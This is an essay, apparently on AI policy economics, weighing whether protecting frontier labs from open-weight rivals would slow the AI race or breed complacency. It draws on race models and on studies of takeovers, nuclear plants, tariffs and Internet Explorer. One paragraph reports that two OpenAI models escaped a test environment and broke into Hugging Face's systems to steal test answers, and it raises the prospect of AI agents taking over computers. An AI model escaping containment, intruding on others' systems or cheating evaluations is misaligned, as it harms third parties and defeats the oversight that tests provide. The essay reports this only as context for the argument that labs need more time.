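The earlier generous estimate was that a shield might add $100 billion, or 10%, to the value of a $1 trillion lab. If all three labs in Gan's main example gained 10%, the effect on the hazard reduction they required for a month of delay would depend on the source of the gain. The required reduction would rise from 8.3% to 8.9% if the whole gain came through a larger prize, fall to 7.6% if it all came through B, and stay at 8.3% if the prize and B rose in proportion.

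A ban on business use would probably raise B more than Π. It would raise prices mainly on easy tasks, which a lab can do well without winning the race. Any closed lab with a decent small model could share in the higher prices, unless competition among those labs pushed prices back down.

Chip controls and limits on distillation are more likely to enlarge the prize, because they would give a lab longer to profit from its newest model before an open developer came close to it. But other closed labs limit this gain, since keeping Moonshot a further three months behind adds little if another closed lab catches up in a few weeks.

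The largest gains that labs hope for also have little to do with open models. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic plans to have AI speed up its own development, the prize is mostly the advantage of starting that process first. A shield could raise the price of this year's models without much effect on how badly a lab wants to win that race. The shield's effect on the race through the size of the prize is therefore probably small, and a ban on business use may even slow the race slightly.

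### Whether open-weight developers are racers

Protecting frontier labs from open-weight competition can slow the race by removing a competitor only if the developer it removes was racing. The best open-weight developers are still about three months behind the leading closed labs.

One version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that such followers don't matter. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader bases its level of safety only on its lead over the second-place team, so removing the fourth or fifth team doesn't affect that level. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer to each other than Moonshot is to any of them, the leader would be no more careful without Moonshot.

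Gan's contest gives a different answer. With κ at 0.075, a developer three months behind is about 80% as likely to win as a lab at the front. If three labs were level and an open developer were three months behind them, the open developer would win the prize 21% of the time and each of the labs 26%. By that measure Moonshot competes almost as strongly as a leading lab, and removing it would slow the race about as much as removing a closed lab.

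This probably overstates the threat from open-weight followers. Gan's contest treats arrival dates as independent, but a developer that learns partly by copying a stronger model has less to copy when the leaders slow down. It would still catch up somewhat if they paused, but it wouldn't overtake them as easily as a lab doing all its own research. A developer that publishes its weights also gives away much of the prize, because any cloud company can then sell access to the model. In Gan's model, it would affect the race more by shrinking the prize, Π, than by competing for it. Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, the race would slow to the pace the labs would choose together, though actual open-weight releases fall far short of that.

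On the other hand, a follower may not stay behind. Kimi K3 already matched the best American models in several areas, and a developer with enough chips and good researchers might eventually lead. If a frontier lab believes this could happen, it will treat the developer as a racer and adjust its pace, even if the belief is wrong.

A ban on business use would least affect the developers most likely to become leaders. Moonshot, for example, could lose its American customers and still train new models with revenue from China and elsewhere. To slow it, a government would have to limit its access to chips or to the outputs of stronger models. Supporters of a shield therefore face a tradeoff, because the measures most likely to remove a racer are also the most likely to enlarge the prize. Removing a racer matters more if Gan's main version is roughly right, but if open developers were never really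 racing, the measures would only enlarge the prize.

A shield could also add closed labs to the race. Meta has already withheld the weights of its newest models, and a rule that made open weights harder to sell would give other developers a reason to do the same. A company that stopped publishing its weights could then compete for the prize. Higher prices on easy tasks might also keep a weak closed lab in business when it would otherwise have given up or merged with a stronger one. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce their number, and protected profits would discourage struggling labs from merging. If a shield kept one such lab going, so that four labs raced instead of three, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's example would rise from 75% to 81%.

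## Whether labs would use a longer lead to slow down

A lab that is three months ahead of its nearest competitor can delay a finished model by two months for testing and still release it first. If protection lengthened the labs' lead over open-weight developers, the labs could use the extra time for such testing. They could also use it to earn more from their existing models or to get further ahead.

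### What labs could do with more time

Amodei argued for more time in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might fail. Researchers can now study deception, cheating and unwanted cyberattacks in models that do these things. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time for alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

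Two developments convinced Amodei that labs need this time now. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

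Amodei's plan begins with a step that Anthropic took alone, giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Limits on speed come later and depend on agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. He is therefore asking mainly for all the labs to slow down together, rather than for one of them to have a longer lead.

Lab employees had asked for something similar on 28 July in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", whose signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, but they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that a lab that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals,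 and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports the same view.

### How much time a shield could add

A ban on business use would add none of this time, because it would not slow Moonshot's training. If chip controls and limits on distillation doubled the open developers' lag from about three months to six, labs would gain three months, far less than the year or two Amodei has in mind. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks even a year or two is too short, because he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China.

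Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues for comparing how fast labs can do research rather than counting a lead of a few months. America has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this lets the American lab do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. On that estimate, the American lab could work at a little over half speed indefinitely without the Chinese lab gaining on it.

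That calculation assumes that each lab does its own research. Parrack calls America's lead functionally illusory if others can recover much of it overnight by distilling American models, stealing weights or copying secret methods. A lab that wanted to slow down would therefore benefit more from chip controls and better defences against copying than from a ban on its rivals' products. But the leading American labs already have this advantage over open-weight developers, and development has sped up anyway. This is probably because they are racing each other, and America's lead over China in computing power doesn't give any of them room to slow down against an American rival.

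Slowing down may also delay labs less than they fear. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. If more careful work had prevented some of those setbacks, OpenAI could have taken that care without falling behind, whether or not it was protected from open-weight competition.

### What the labs have promised

Two of the labs have included provisions about rivals in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more capable. Since February 2026, its promise to delay has applied only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

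Anthropic's promise depends on it having a significant lead, which a closed rival can prevent more easily than an open-weight developer can. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic, Anthropic has no significant lead, however far behind Moonshot is. Protection from open-weight competition would matter only if Anthropic were already well ahead of every closed lab and its closest pursuer were an open-weight developer. In that case, three more months might make the lead "significant", although Anthropic itself would decide whether it did.

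Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to weaken its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

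An open-weight developer is more likely than a closed lab to trigger the clause, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A closed lab could also release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, but it could strengthen them later. Chip controls and limits on distillation could delay an open model becoming dangerous enough for the clause to apply. A ban on business use could not, because attackers could still download the model. This is a reason to favour those two measures, though it concerns keeping existing safeguards rather than slowing down.

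An older OpenAI promise applies when the company is behind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Only a leading developer could trigger that commitment, and for now that would be a closed rival.

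Anthropic has since voluntarily given up a little time. It has delayed one pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. It is also trying a 14-day version of a waiting period that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposal would legally require labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

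Lifland's group estimated that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would reach full automation of that research about two weeks later and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. The group also estimated that the six-week delay sets Anthropic back only two or three days, because other research continued in the meantime, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the setback. Four weeks is much shorter than Anthropic's present lead over open-weight developers, so it didn't need protection from them to take these steps. But four weeks could be most of its lead over another closed lab.

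Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is unconvinced. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes left it no choice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for a slower race is currently winning it.

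A lab that values its lead for the influence it brings also has a reason not to give it up by slowing down. Anthropic hopes to set an example of safe practice that other labs copy. Amodei thinks this works best when Anthropic is the leading company, though he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A government that wants its companies ahead of China's likewise has a reason not to let them slow down. Anthropic argues in a paper on the year 2028 that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and a lead given up by slowing down can't also serve that purpose.

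### When a leading firm slows down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government requiring it. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its technology, at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety research, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

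In the simplest version the danger, λ, is the same however far ahead of safety the technology is. The firms avoid it by advancing no faster than safety research does, which means giving up some growth in profit:

- If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). It improves its own product more slowly, but so does its rival.
- If one firm slows while the other keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow in return.

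When λ is below the first amount, the firms race. When λ is above the second, each has a reason to slow down even if its rival never does, so they cannot keep racing forever. When λ is between the two amounts, two firms that start level will either both race or both slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. So Axios's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the rival does, fits only when the danger is low.

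In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is equivalent to 0.9. One firm is slightly ahead, by 0.1 units of capability, and has just reached the limit of what safety research can handle. If it races, its expected profit is 0.345 times its current yearly profit. If it slows down, its rival catches up, and the multiple is 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The same formulas give 0.370 if the rival slows down once the two are level.

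In this model, the leading firm has to give up its lead to be careful, which is worthwhile only if the follower will then slow down too. Moonshot is outside the reach of American law, and a lab may well expect it never to slow down. The best argument for protection in this model is that it could help the remaining labs reach an understanding to slow down, if it removed such a rival entirely instead of just taking some of its customers.

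A longer lead makes the leading firm less willing to slow down, because it would have to wait longer for its rival to catch up and would lose a larger advantage in the meantime. With the other numbers unchanged, slowing is worth 0.353 at a lead of 0.2 and 0.344 at a lead of 0.3. The second value is slightly less than racing is worth, even if the rival would slow down as soon as it caught up. Throughout the middle range of danger, a firm that is far enough ahead always prefers to race.

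The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives the opposite result when every team knows the others' capabilities, since the leading team then becomes more careful as its lead grows. Their model has a single finish line, so a team that is sure to cross it first can give up the lead it doesn't need and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a team earns money every day it is ahead. AI labs have both kinds of reward, but so far the reward for a better AI system has come mainly from daily sales, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is at least as good a guide.

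Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble slowing down together if they can hide their progress. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival notices, and the lead grows the longer the firm keeps its model internal. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would help rivals notice sooner, which is a good reason to take Amodei's first step. Protection from open-weight competition might have the opposite effect. Labs that fear an open-weight release next month have a reason to put their best models on sale, and with less competition they could keep them private for longer.

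### What a head start is worth

Gan's contest, from the previous section, gives a rough estimate of how much each month of delay lowers a lab's odds of winning. With κ at 0.075 a month, a three-month lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^0.225, or only about 1.25. The table shows the effect for a lab with one rival.

| Lead over the rival | Odds of winning | Chance of winning | Chance lost per further month of delay |
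|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 1.9 points |
| 3 months | 1.25 | 56% | 1.9 points |
| 6 months | 1.57 | 61% | 1.8 points |
| 12 months | 2.46 | 71% | 1.5 points |
| 24 months | 6.05 | 86% | 0.9 points |

Doubling a lab's lead from three months to six hardly changes how much it would lose by waiting. The lab would need a lead of about two years to lose half as much from a month's delay as a lab with no lead would. On these numbers, protection from open-weight competition would give labs almost no new reason to slow down.

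By these figures, labs also lose less by waiting than they seem to think. A lab that gave up its whole three-month lead would lower its chance of winning by only six percentage points. But Gan chose κ to produce a race of a certain speed, and nobody has measured it. If AI soon speeds up its own development, a short lead could matter far more. With κ four times as large, a month of waiting would lower a lab's chance of winning by 6.2 points if it had a three-month lead and by 3.7 points if it had a six-month lead. A longer lead would then matter more, but waiting would still reduce the lab's chance of winning by about twice as much as it does in the table.

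Even a lab willing to make this sacrifice could not do much by itself. Suppose one of the three racing labs in Gan's main example cuts its capability research from half of its computing power to 0.06%, the level the labs would choose together. The other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a rule bound all three to 0.06%, it would fall to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would. A smaller cut does about as badly. If one lab goes down to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

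Rivals may even respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. Gan finds that, with N labs, they slow down if the prize, Π, is more than N(N − 2) times B, the value that every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if it is less. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the ratio he assumes. A ban on business use would probably raise B more than Π, pushing labs towards speeding up, while chip controls would do the reverse. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down somewhat. The number of closed labs remaining therefore matters more for this response than the few months of lead that a shield might add.

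Labs don't yet share a rule on how fast they develop AI. On 29 September 2026 six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to safety controls and independent audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and doesn't cover speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model of it. Labs might break competition law if they agreed among themselves to slow down, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

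### Whether publishing everything would slow the race

Longer leads might be the wrong goal. Gan proves that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, labs would race no faster than a common rule allows.

If the labs shared their findings, they would all work from the same frontier. A lab that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself, so it could not improve its chance of winning the prize. It would also bear more of the danger it creates. When three labs keep their findings private, each lab's research adds only to the risk from its own models, which is a third of the total. With shared findings, a lab's research changes the danger and the arrival date in the same proportion for everyone, so the lab weighs the two exactly as the whole industry would.

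In the main example, the period of danger would then last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. Most of the change comes from ending the contest. If the labs kept their findings private but speed no longer affected who won the prize, the period would last 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. A developer that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes. Labs also keep some research private, which restores the reason to hurry. Finally, foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish, an effect he leaves out of the model.

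Today's open-weight releases fall short in all three ways. The leading closed labs don't publish their best models, and the labs that do are mostly followers. People also learn much less from weights than from findings. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it without learning how Moonshot chose its training data. And since most of the strong open models are Chinese, the closed labs and the open developers would be foreign rivals.

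It is therefore hard to say how much of the benefit today's open models provide. Gan's proof covers complete publication, and half as much openness might not bring half the slowdown. Open releases do shrink the reward for being first, as the previous section described, and protecting labs from them would undo some of that. But the catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, and he doesn't count the harm attackers could do with published capabilities. That harm is a good reason not to want complete publication in practice.

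### Haste in structural biology

Most of this argument rests on theoretical models whose parameters nobody has measured. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how racing to publish affects quality in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. The archive also records objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, which Hill and Stein used to compare quality.

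Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure looked before teams began work on it. The most promising projects attracted more competing teams, and scientists finished them faster but did lower-quality work. Important molecules might also be harder to work on, which could explain the lower quality, so Hill and Stein looked at scientists in structural genomics programmes, whose jobs depend less on publishing first. The link between a project's promise and low quality was weaker for them, so competition for credit probably explains a good part of that link.

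This is good evidence that skilled people do hastier work when a rival may finish first, even when they care about the result, and it supports the claim that a lab with no close rival would take more time. But the biologists hurried because other teams could beat them to the same structure, and a frontier lab's equivalent rivals are the other closed labs. An open-weight developer three months behind is more like a group that repeats the work after publication. The projects with the largest rewards also drew the most competitors and the most haste, so if protection from open-weight competition made being first more profitable, the remaining labs could hurry too.

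The study measures the quality of a finished product, which is closer to customer-facing safety than to third-party safety. Publishing a poor structure embarrasses the team, and other scientists can notice the errors and solve the structure again. Customers rarely see tests for dangerous capabilities, so labs have less reason to fear being caught skipping one. Haste could therefore reduce third-party safety by more than it reduced quality in biology.

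## Whether protected firms grow complacent

A lab with fewer rivals might rush less, but it might also put in less effort. Opponents of a ban on Chinese models worry about the second effect. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that bans reduce the incentive to innovate, as it says American tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles have done, while also raising prices in the United States. It offers no measurements, and its argument is about innovation rather than safety. Innovation and safety can move in opposite directions, since a lab that innovates less also builds fewer dangerous models.

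### What the theories predict for safety

The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." He meant that managers with few rivals can give up some profit for an easier job, by putting off difficult decisions. Cancelling a profitable model because it failed a safety test is a difficult decision, and so is risking billions of dollars on a training run. Hicks's idea suggests that a protected lab would do less of both, and gives no reason to expect one to fall more than the other.

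Kenneth Arrow argued more precisely in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a competitive firm would, because the product replaces the monopolist's own sales. Suppose a lab's current model earns $10 billion a year and its next one would earn $12 billion. A lab with no rivals gains only $2 billion a year by releasing the new model. If open and closed rivals were about to match the current model and cut its earnings to $4 billion, releasing the new one would add $8 billion a year.

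Arrow's argument applies to customer-facing safety as much as to any other improvement that buyers will pay for. Third-party safety brings in little revenue with or without rivals, so the argument implies no direct change in spending on it.

Arrow's argument does favour protection in one way, though, because a lab with fewer rivals loses less by delaying a release. Each month the lab holds back its new model, it loses the extra profit the model would have earned, which is about $170 million with no rivals and $670 million with both open and closed rivals. A shield would remove only the open ones. If the old model then earned $5 billion a year instead of $4 billion, a month of testing would cost $580 million, about an eighth less than before. This saving would disappear if the shield also added $1 billion a year to what the new model earned.

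Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argued in *Competition and Innovation* that the effect of competition depends on how close firms are in technology. When firms are level, tougher competition reduces the profit from standing still by more than the profit from pulling ahead, so each firm innovates more. A firm far behind can at best draw level with its rivals, and tougher competition reduces the profit it would earn by doing so, which discourages it from innovating. Innovation should therefore rise with competition at first and fall once competition becomes intense, in an inverted U. They found this shape in the patents of 311 British firms from 1973 to 1994, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data, so the inverted U may not hold everywhere.

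The leading labs are closely matched, which should give them the strongest incentive to innovate to get ahead of each other. But a lab gets ahead by improving what customers pay for. If it moves researchers and chips away from third-party safety to do so, competition could increase innovation while reducing third-party safety. In that case, evidence that protected firms innovate less is weak evidence that a protected lab would be less careful.

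### Managers protected from takeover

Thirty American states passed laws between 1985 and 1991 that made hostile takeovers harder. The laws let a company's board block, for three to five years, the mergers and asset sales that a raider would use to pay for the purchase. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used these laws to study what managers do when they have less reason to fear losing their jobs.

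Each law covered companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. Delaware, for example, passed its law in 1988. The researchers could then compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company. Both faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers had gained protection. The sample contains 224,188 yearly observations of factories from 1976 to 1995.

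Bertrand and Mullainathan found that at protected companies, production workers' wages rose by about 1% and white-collar wages by about 4%. The companies closed fewer old factories and also opened fewer new ones, so their overall size didn't change. Productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1%. Capital spending didn't rise either, which is a problem for Jensen's view that managers who are free to choose will spend on growth. The managers seem to have avoided hard decisions and raised pay to avoid conflict with their staff.

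More than 1,200 AI workers signed July's statement on slowing development, so a frontier lab manager who wants to avoid conflict with staff might agree to the tests and delays they ask for. This is speculative, but it shows that slack doesn't have to come at the expense of safety.

The study is about protection from takeovers, not from competitors. Giroud and Mueller reexamined the same laws in 2010 and found that they hurt performance only in industries with little competition. In competitive industries, managers who were safe from takeover still had to keep up with other firms. Karpoff and Wittry argued in 2018 that court rulings and earlier laws had already changed how much protection many companies had, which makes the timing of these laws a less reliable test of protection's effects than it appears. If Giroud and Mueller are right, protection from open-weight competition would make labs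 complacent only if the remaining labs stopped competing with each other.

### Nuclear plants and hospitals

From the late 1990s, deregulation moved about half of American nuclear plants from utilities with government-set prices into competitive electricity markets. Critics expected the new owners to cut corners on safety. Hausman (2014) compared these plants' safety records before and after the change with those of plants that stayed under price regulation. She tracked fires, workers' radiation exposure, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. By all four measures, the plants in competitive markets did no worse, and their records may have improved, even though they were generating much more electricity.

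The improvement is doubtful. Dangerous events are rare, so her estimates are noisy. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected several problems in the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. It is safer to conclude that competition didn't make the plants more dangerous by these measures, none of which captures the risk of a meltdown.

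To judge whether Hausman's result would carry over to AI, it helps to know whether a firm loses more output by having accidents or by preventing them. Hausman explains that a nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so in a competitive market its owner earns a large profit on every hour of operation and loses that profit whenever a fault shuts the plant down. Under the old rules, utilities charged customers enough to cover their costs, which weakened the incentive to prevent faults. In the metal mines that Charles and colleagues studied, by contrast, higher prices made safety worse because maintenance interrupted production.

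A lab is like the nuclear plant when its coding agent breaks and customers stop using it, but more like the mine when it must hold back a working model to test whether attackers could misuse it. Hausman also thinks her result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and labs have no such regulator. She warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon might skip repairs.

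Her explanation also supports the complacency argument less than it first seems to. The owners had reason to be careful because they made a large profit on each hour of output, not because they had many rivals. Labs protected from open-weight competition would still bear the full cost of an outage, and the protection might increase the profit they lose in one.

Bloom, Propper, Seiler and Van Reenen (2015), in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*, directly tested how having one more rival affects a hospital's management. They interviewed managers and doctors at 100 English public hospitals and scored each hospital on 18 practices, such as how it tracked performance and dealt with poor results. Simply comparing hospitals with more and fewer rivals would be misleading, because a badly run hospital might attract rivals or lead the government to close its neighbours. The researchers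 therefore used differences in how close local elections were. English governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies where they might lose the next election, because hospital cuts can lose them votes. In 2001 a retired doctor took a government minister's seat by campaigning over cuts to the local hospital. Areas with close elections have thus kept more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well the hospitals are run.

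In a study of hospitals, one extra rival nearby raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and also improved heart-attack survival. This is the best evidence here that competition makes an organisation work more carefully. A lab also needs good management to notice warning signs and act on them. But the patients who benefit from a well-run hospital are the same people who choose it, so the study is about safety for customers, not third parties.

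### What firms improve when tariffs fall

Tariffs protect manufacturers from foreign competition, so removing one shows roughly how that protection affected them. Amiti and Khandelwal (2011), in *Import Competition and Quality Upgrading*, followed about 10,000 products that 56 countries exported to the United States between 1990 and 2005. They inferred quality from prices and sales. If two countries' trousers cost the same and one country sells far more of them, its trousers are probably better. They compared each product's growth in quality over five years with the tariff that protected its makers in the exporting country.

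For rich countries, a tariff 10 percentage points lower was associated with 5.6% faster quality growth if the product was close to the best in the world, and 4.2% slower growth if it was far behind. Aghion and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, because leaders try to escape competition and laggards give up. The pattern was weak or absent in countries that made it hard to start or run a business, probably because lower tariffs brought little competition there.

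Frontier labs are by definition close to the best in the world, so this suggests they would improve their products more slowly if protected. Electric vehicles are therefore a poor analogy, since American carmakers were trying to catch up with Chinese ones and, according to the theory, protection can help firms that are behind. But quality here means whatever makes buyers willing to pay more. For a lab, that would include both reliability and the power of the model, so protection that slowed improvement in both would have mixed effects on safety.

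Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, comes closer to separating the two kinds of safety. She studied 34 large cuts in American tariffs from 1992 onward, which lowered the tariff from 2.6% to 1.3% on average. She matched each of 254 affected companies to a similar one whose tariff hadn't fallen much, and compared their scores from KLD, a firm that rates companies for socially minded investors. KLD gives a company a point, called a strength, for each good practice it recognises.

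Over the three years after a cut, the affected companies gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than the others, an increase of 18 to 23% on their earlier average of 1.75. The gains were very uneven:

| Who benefits from the practice | Extra strengths after a tariff cut |
|---|---|
| Employees | 0.173 |
| Customers | 0.134 |
| The environment | 0.057 |
| Society at large | 0.001 |

Employees and customers received about 84% of the improvement, and society at large received none. Companies that sold to consumers also responded about twice as strongly as those that sold to other businesses. Flammer thinks the companies were trying to stand out from cheaper foreign rivals, and a company can do that only with things its customers or staff notice. If labs behave the same way, open-weight competition gives them a reason to improve customer-facing safety but almost none to improve third-party safety.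 Protecting labs from that competition could then weaken customer-facing safety and would leave third-party safety about the same.

Two features of the study limit this conclusion. Flammer counted only strengths and left out KLD's separate list of concerns, so a company could score higher without doing less harm, for example by adding child care for its staff even as import competition led to more injuries. She also could not study a rise in protection, because her period included only two large tariff increases. A lab that already has a safety team might keep it after its rivals disappear.

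Results from other studies point in the same direction. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2020) covers about 1,800 firms in 47 countries and finds that stricter competition law goes with more corporate responsibility. ECGI's *When market frictions reduce carbon performance improves* links American tariff cuts to lower carbon emissions relative to firms' size. Carbon mostly harms outsiders, so this is the one result that appears to contradict Flammer's. However, competition gives any firm a reason to save money by burning less fuel, while a lab saves no money by refusing to help an attacker.

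### Internet Explorer after the browser war

The closest precedent for open-weight competition is the web browser market, where a free product with public code challenged a dominant company. Netscape led this market in the mid-1990s, until Microsoft began giving Internet Explorer away with Windows. As the two companies raced, Microsoft released five major versions in under four years, and by 1999 it had more than 1,000 people working on the browser. It also added ActiveX, which let web pages run programs with the user's full access to the computer. Attackers later exploited this feature heavily.

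Internet Explorer 6 came out in August 2001, and within about a year Microsoft had around 95% of the market. The company moved many of the browser's developers to other projects. In May 2003 a Microsoft manager announced that it would no longer release new versions separately from Windows, so users would have to wait for the next Windows to get one. Microsoft kept fixing bugs, but users went more than five years without a new major version.

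Its security record in those years was terrible. In June 2004 attackers broke into ordinary websites and used flaws in Internet Explorer to plant software that recorded what visitors typed. Microsoft hadn't yet fixed all of the flaws, so even people who had installed every update were at risk, and the US government's computer emergency team listed switching browsers among the possible defences. The security company Scanit found that Internet Explorer had a publicly known, unrepaired hole on all but seven days of 2004, while Firefox and its relatives had one on 56 days. Part of this gap may exist because researchers and criminals look hardest at the program that nearly everyone uses.

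The harm went beyond Microsoft's customers, because criminals used hijacked computers to send spam and attack websites.

The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that had taken over the code Netscape published in 1998, released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. The browser was free and didn't support ActiveX, and users downloaded it 100 million times in its first year. In February 2005 Bill Gates announced that Microsoft would release Internet Explorer 7 for people who already had Windows XP, reversing its 2003 decision. The new version came out in October 2006 with a filter against fraudulent websites and tighter limits on ActiveX. Further versions followed in 2009 and 2011, by which time Google's Chrome was also competing.

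### How much of the change was due to Firefox

Microsoft's effort to improve security began almost three years before Firefox 1.0. In January 2002 Gates told all employees to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The company then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people trained and searched the code for faults. After the Blaster worm spread through Windows computers in August 2003, Microsoft moved developers from the next version of Windows to a large security update for Windows XP. That update arrived in August 2004, three months before Firefox 1.0, and stopped web pages from installing ActiveX programs without the user's permission.

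Competition from Firefox can't explain those measures. They are also evidence against a simple theory of complacency. Microsoft had about 95% of the browser market and nearly as much of the market for PC operating systems, yet it delayed its next flagship product to make the current one safer. Its dominance may have made that possible, since the delay would have cost a company with a close rival in operating systems much more.

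Open-source competition may still have contributed to the 2002 decision. Two worms had attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, and that September the consultancy Gartner advised badly affected businesses to look at alternatives, including the open-source Apache. Apache already ran more websites than Microsoft's product. Microsoft dominated the desktop but was losing to an open-source rival on servers, and its business customers could credibly threaten to leave.

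The change Firefox most plausibly caused was Microsoft's release of Internet Explorer 7 for Windows XP. Microsoft had already planned a new browser for the next version of Windows, which went on sale to consumers in January 2007, only three months after Internet Explorer 7 came out. So Firefox probably made the better browser available only a little earlier, but it also led Microsoft to offer that browser to hundreds of millions of people who weren't about to buy a new version of Windows. Microsoft said it did this because customers wanted more security sooner, and on Windows XP. Customers presumably wanted that in 2003 too, but few of them had a good alternative then.

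Competition did less for people who kept using older versions of Internet Explorer. Brian Krebs of *The Washington Post* counted 284 days in 2006 when attack code was publicly available for serious, unpatched flaws in version 6 and earlier, compared with nine days for Firefox. Microsoft was still slow to fix these versions after two years of losing users to Firefox.

The case therefore supports a limited version of the complacency argument. Without a rival, Microsoft let its browser stagnate, and an open-source competitor helped restart work on it. But the earlier race with Netscape had produced the feature that made the browser so dangerous, and Microsoft began its largest security effort when it had almost no competition in browsers. Worms, angry customers and lost business in another market seem to have mattered more than the number of rival browsers.

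### Why labs would probably not go the way of Internet Explorer

Labs protected from open-weight competition would be in a very different position from Microsoft in 2002. After September's price war, it is hard to imagine OpenAI or Anthropic leaving its best model unchanged for five years while competing with the other. Labs also lose revenue as soon as customers leave, whereas Microsoft gave its browser away and had less reason to notice when users left. Giroud and Mueller's finding supports the same conclusion.

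If protected labs grew complacent, they would most likely do so in the market for small, cheap models. Open weights hold down prices most on easy tasks, and they probably put the most pressure on quality there too. If a bank or an airline could no longer switch to an open model, a lab might take longer to fix a small model that gives the company's customers wrong answers. The effect would be moderate, because other closed labs also sell small models, and it would fall on customer-facing safety. The most capable models could do the most harm to outsiders, but the competition that keeps labs from growing complacent about those models doesn't come from open-weight developers.

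That would change if protection helped one lab pull far ahead of the others or buy them. The dominant lab would resemble Microsoft after it beat Netscape. In the racing models, such a lab has the least reason to hurry, and in the theories of complacency, it has the least reason to make an effort.

### Whether complacency would make AI more dangerous

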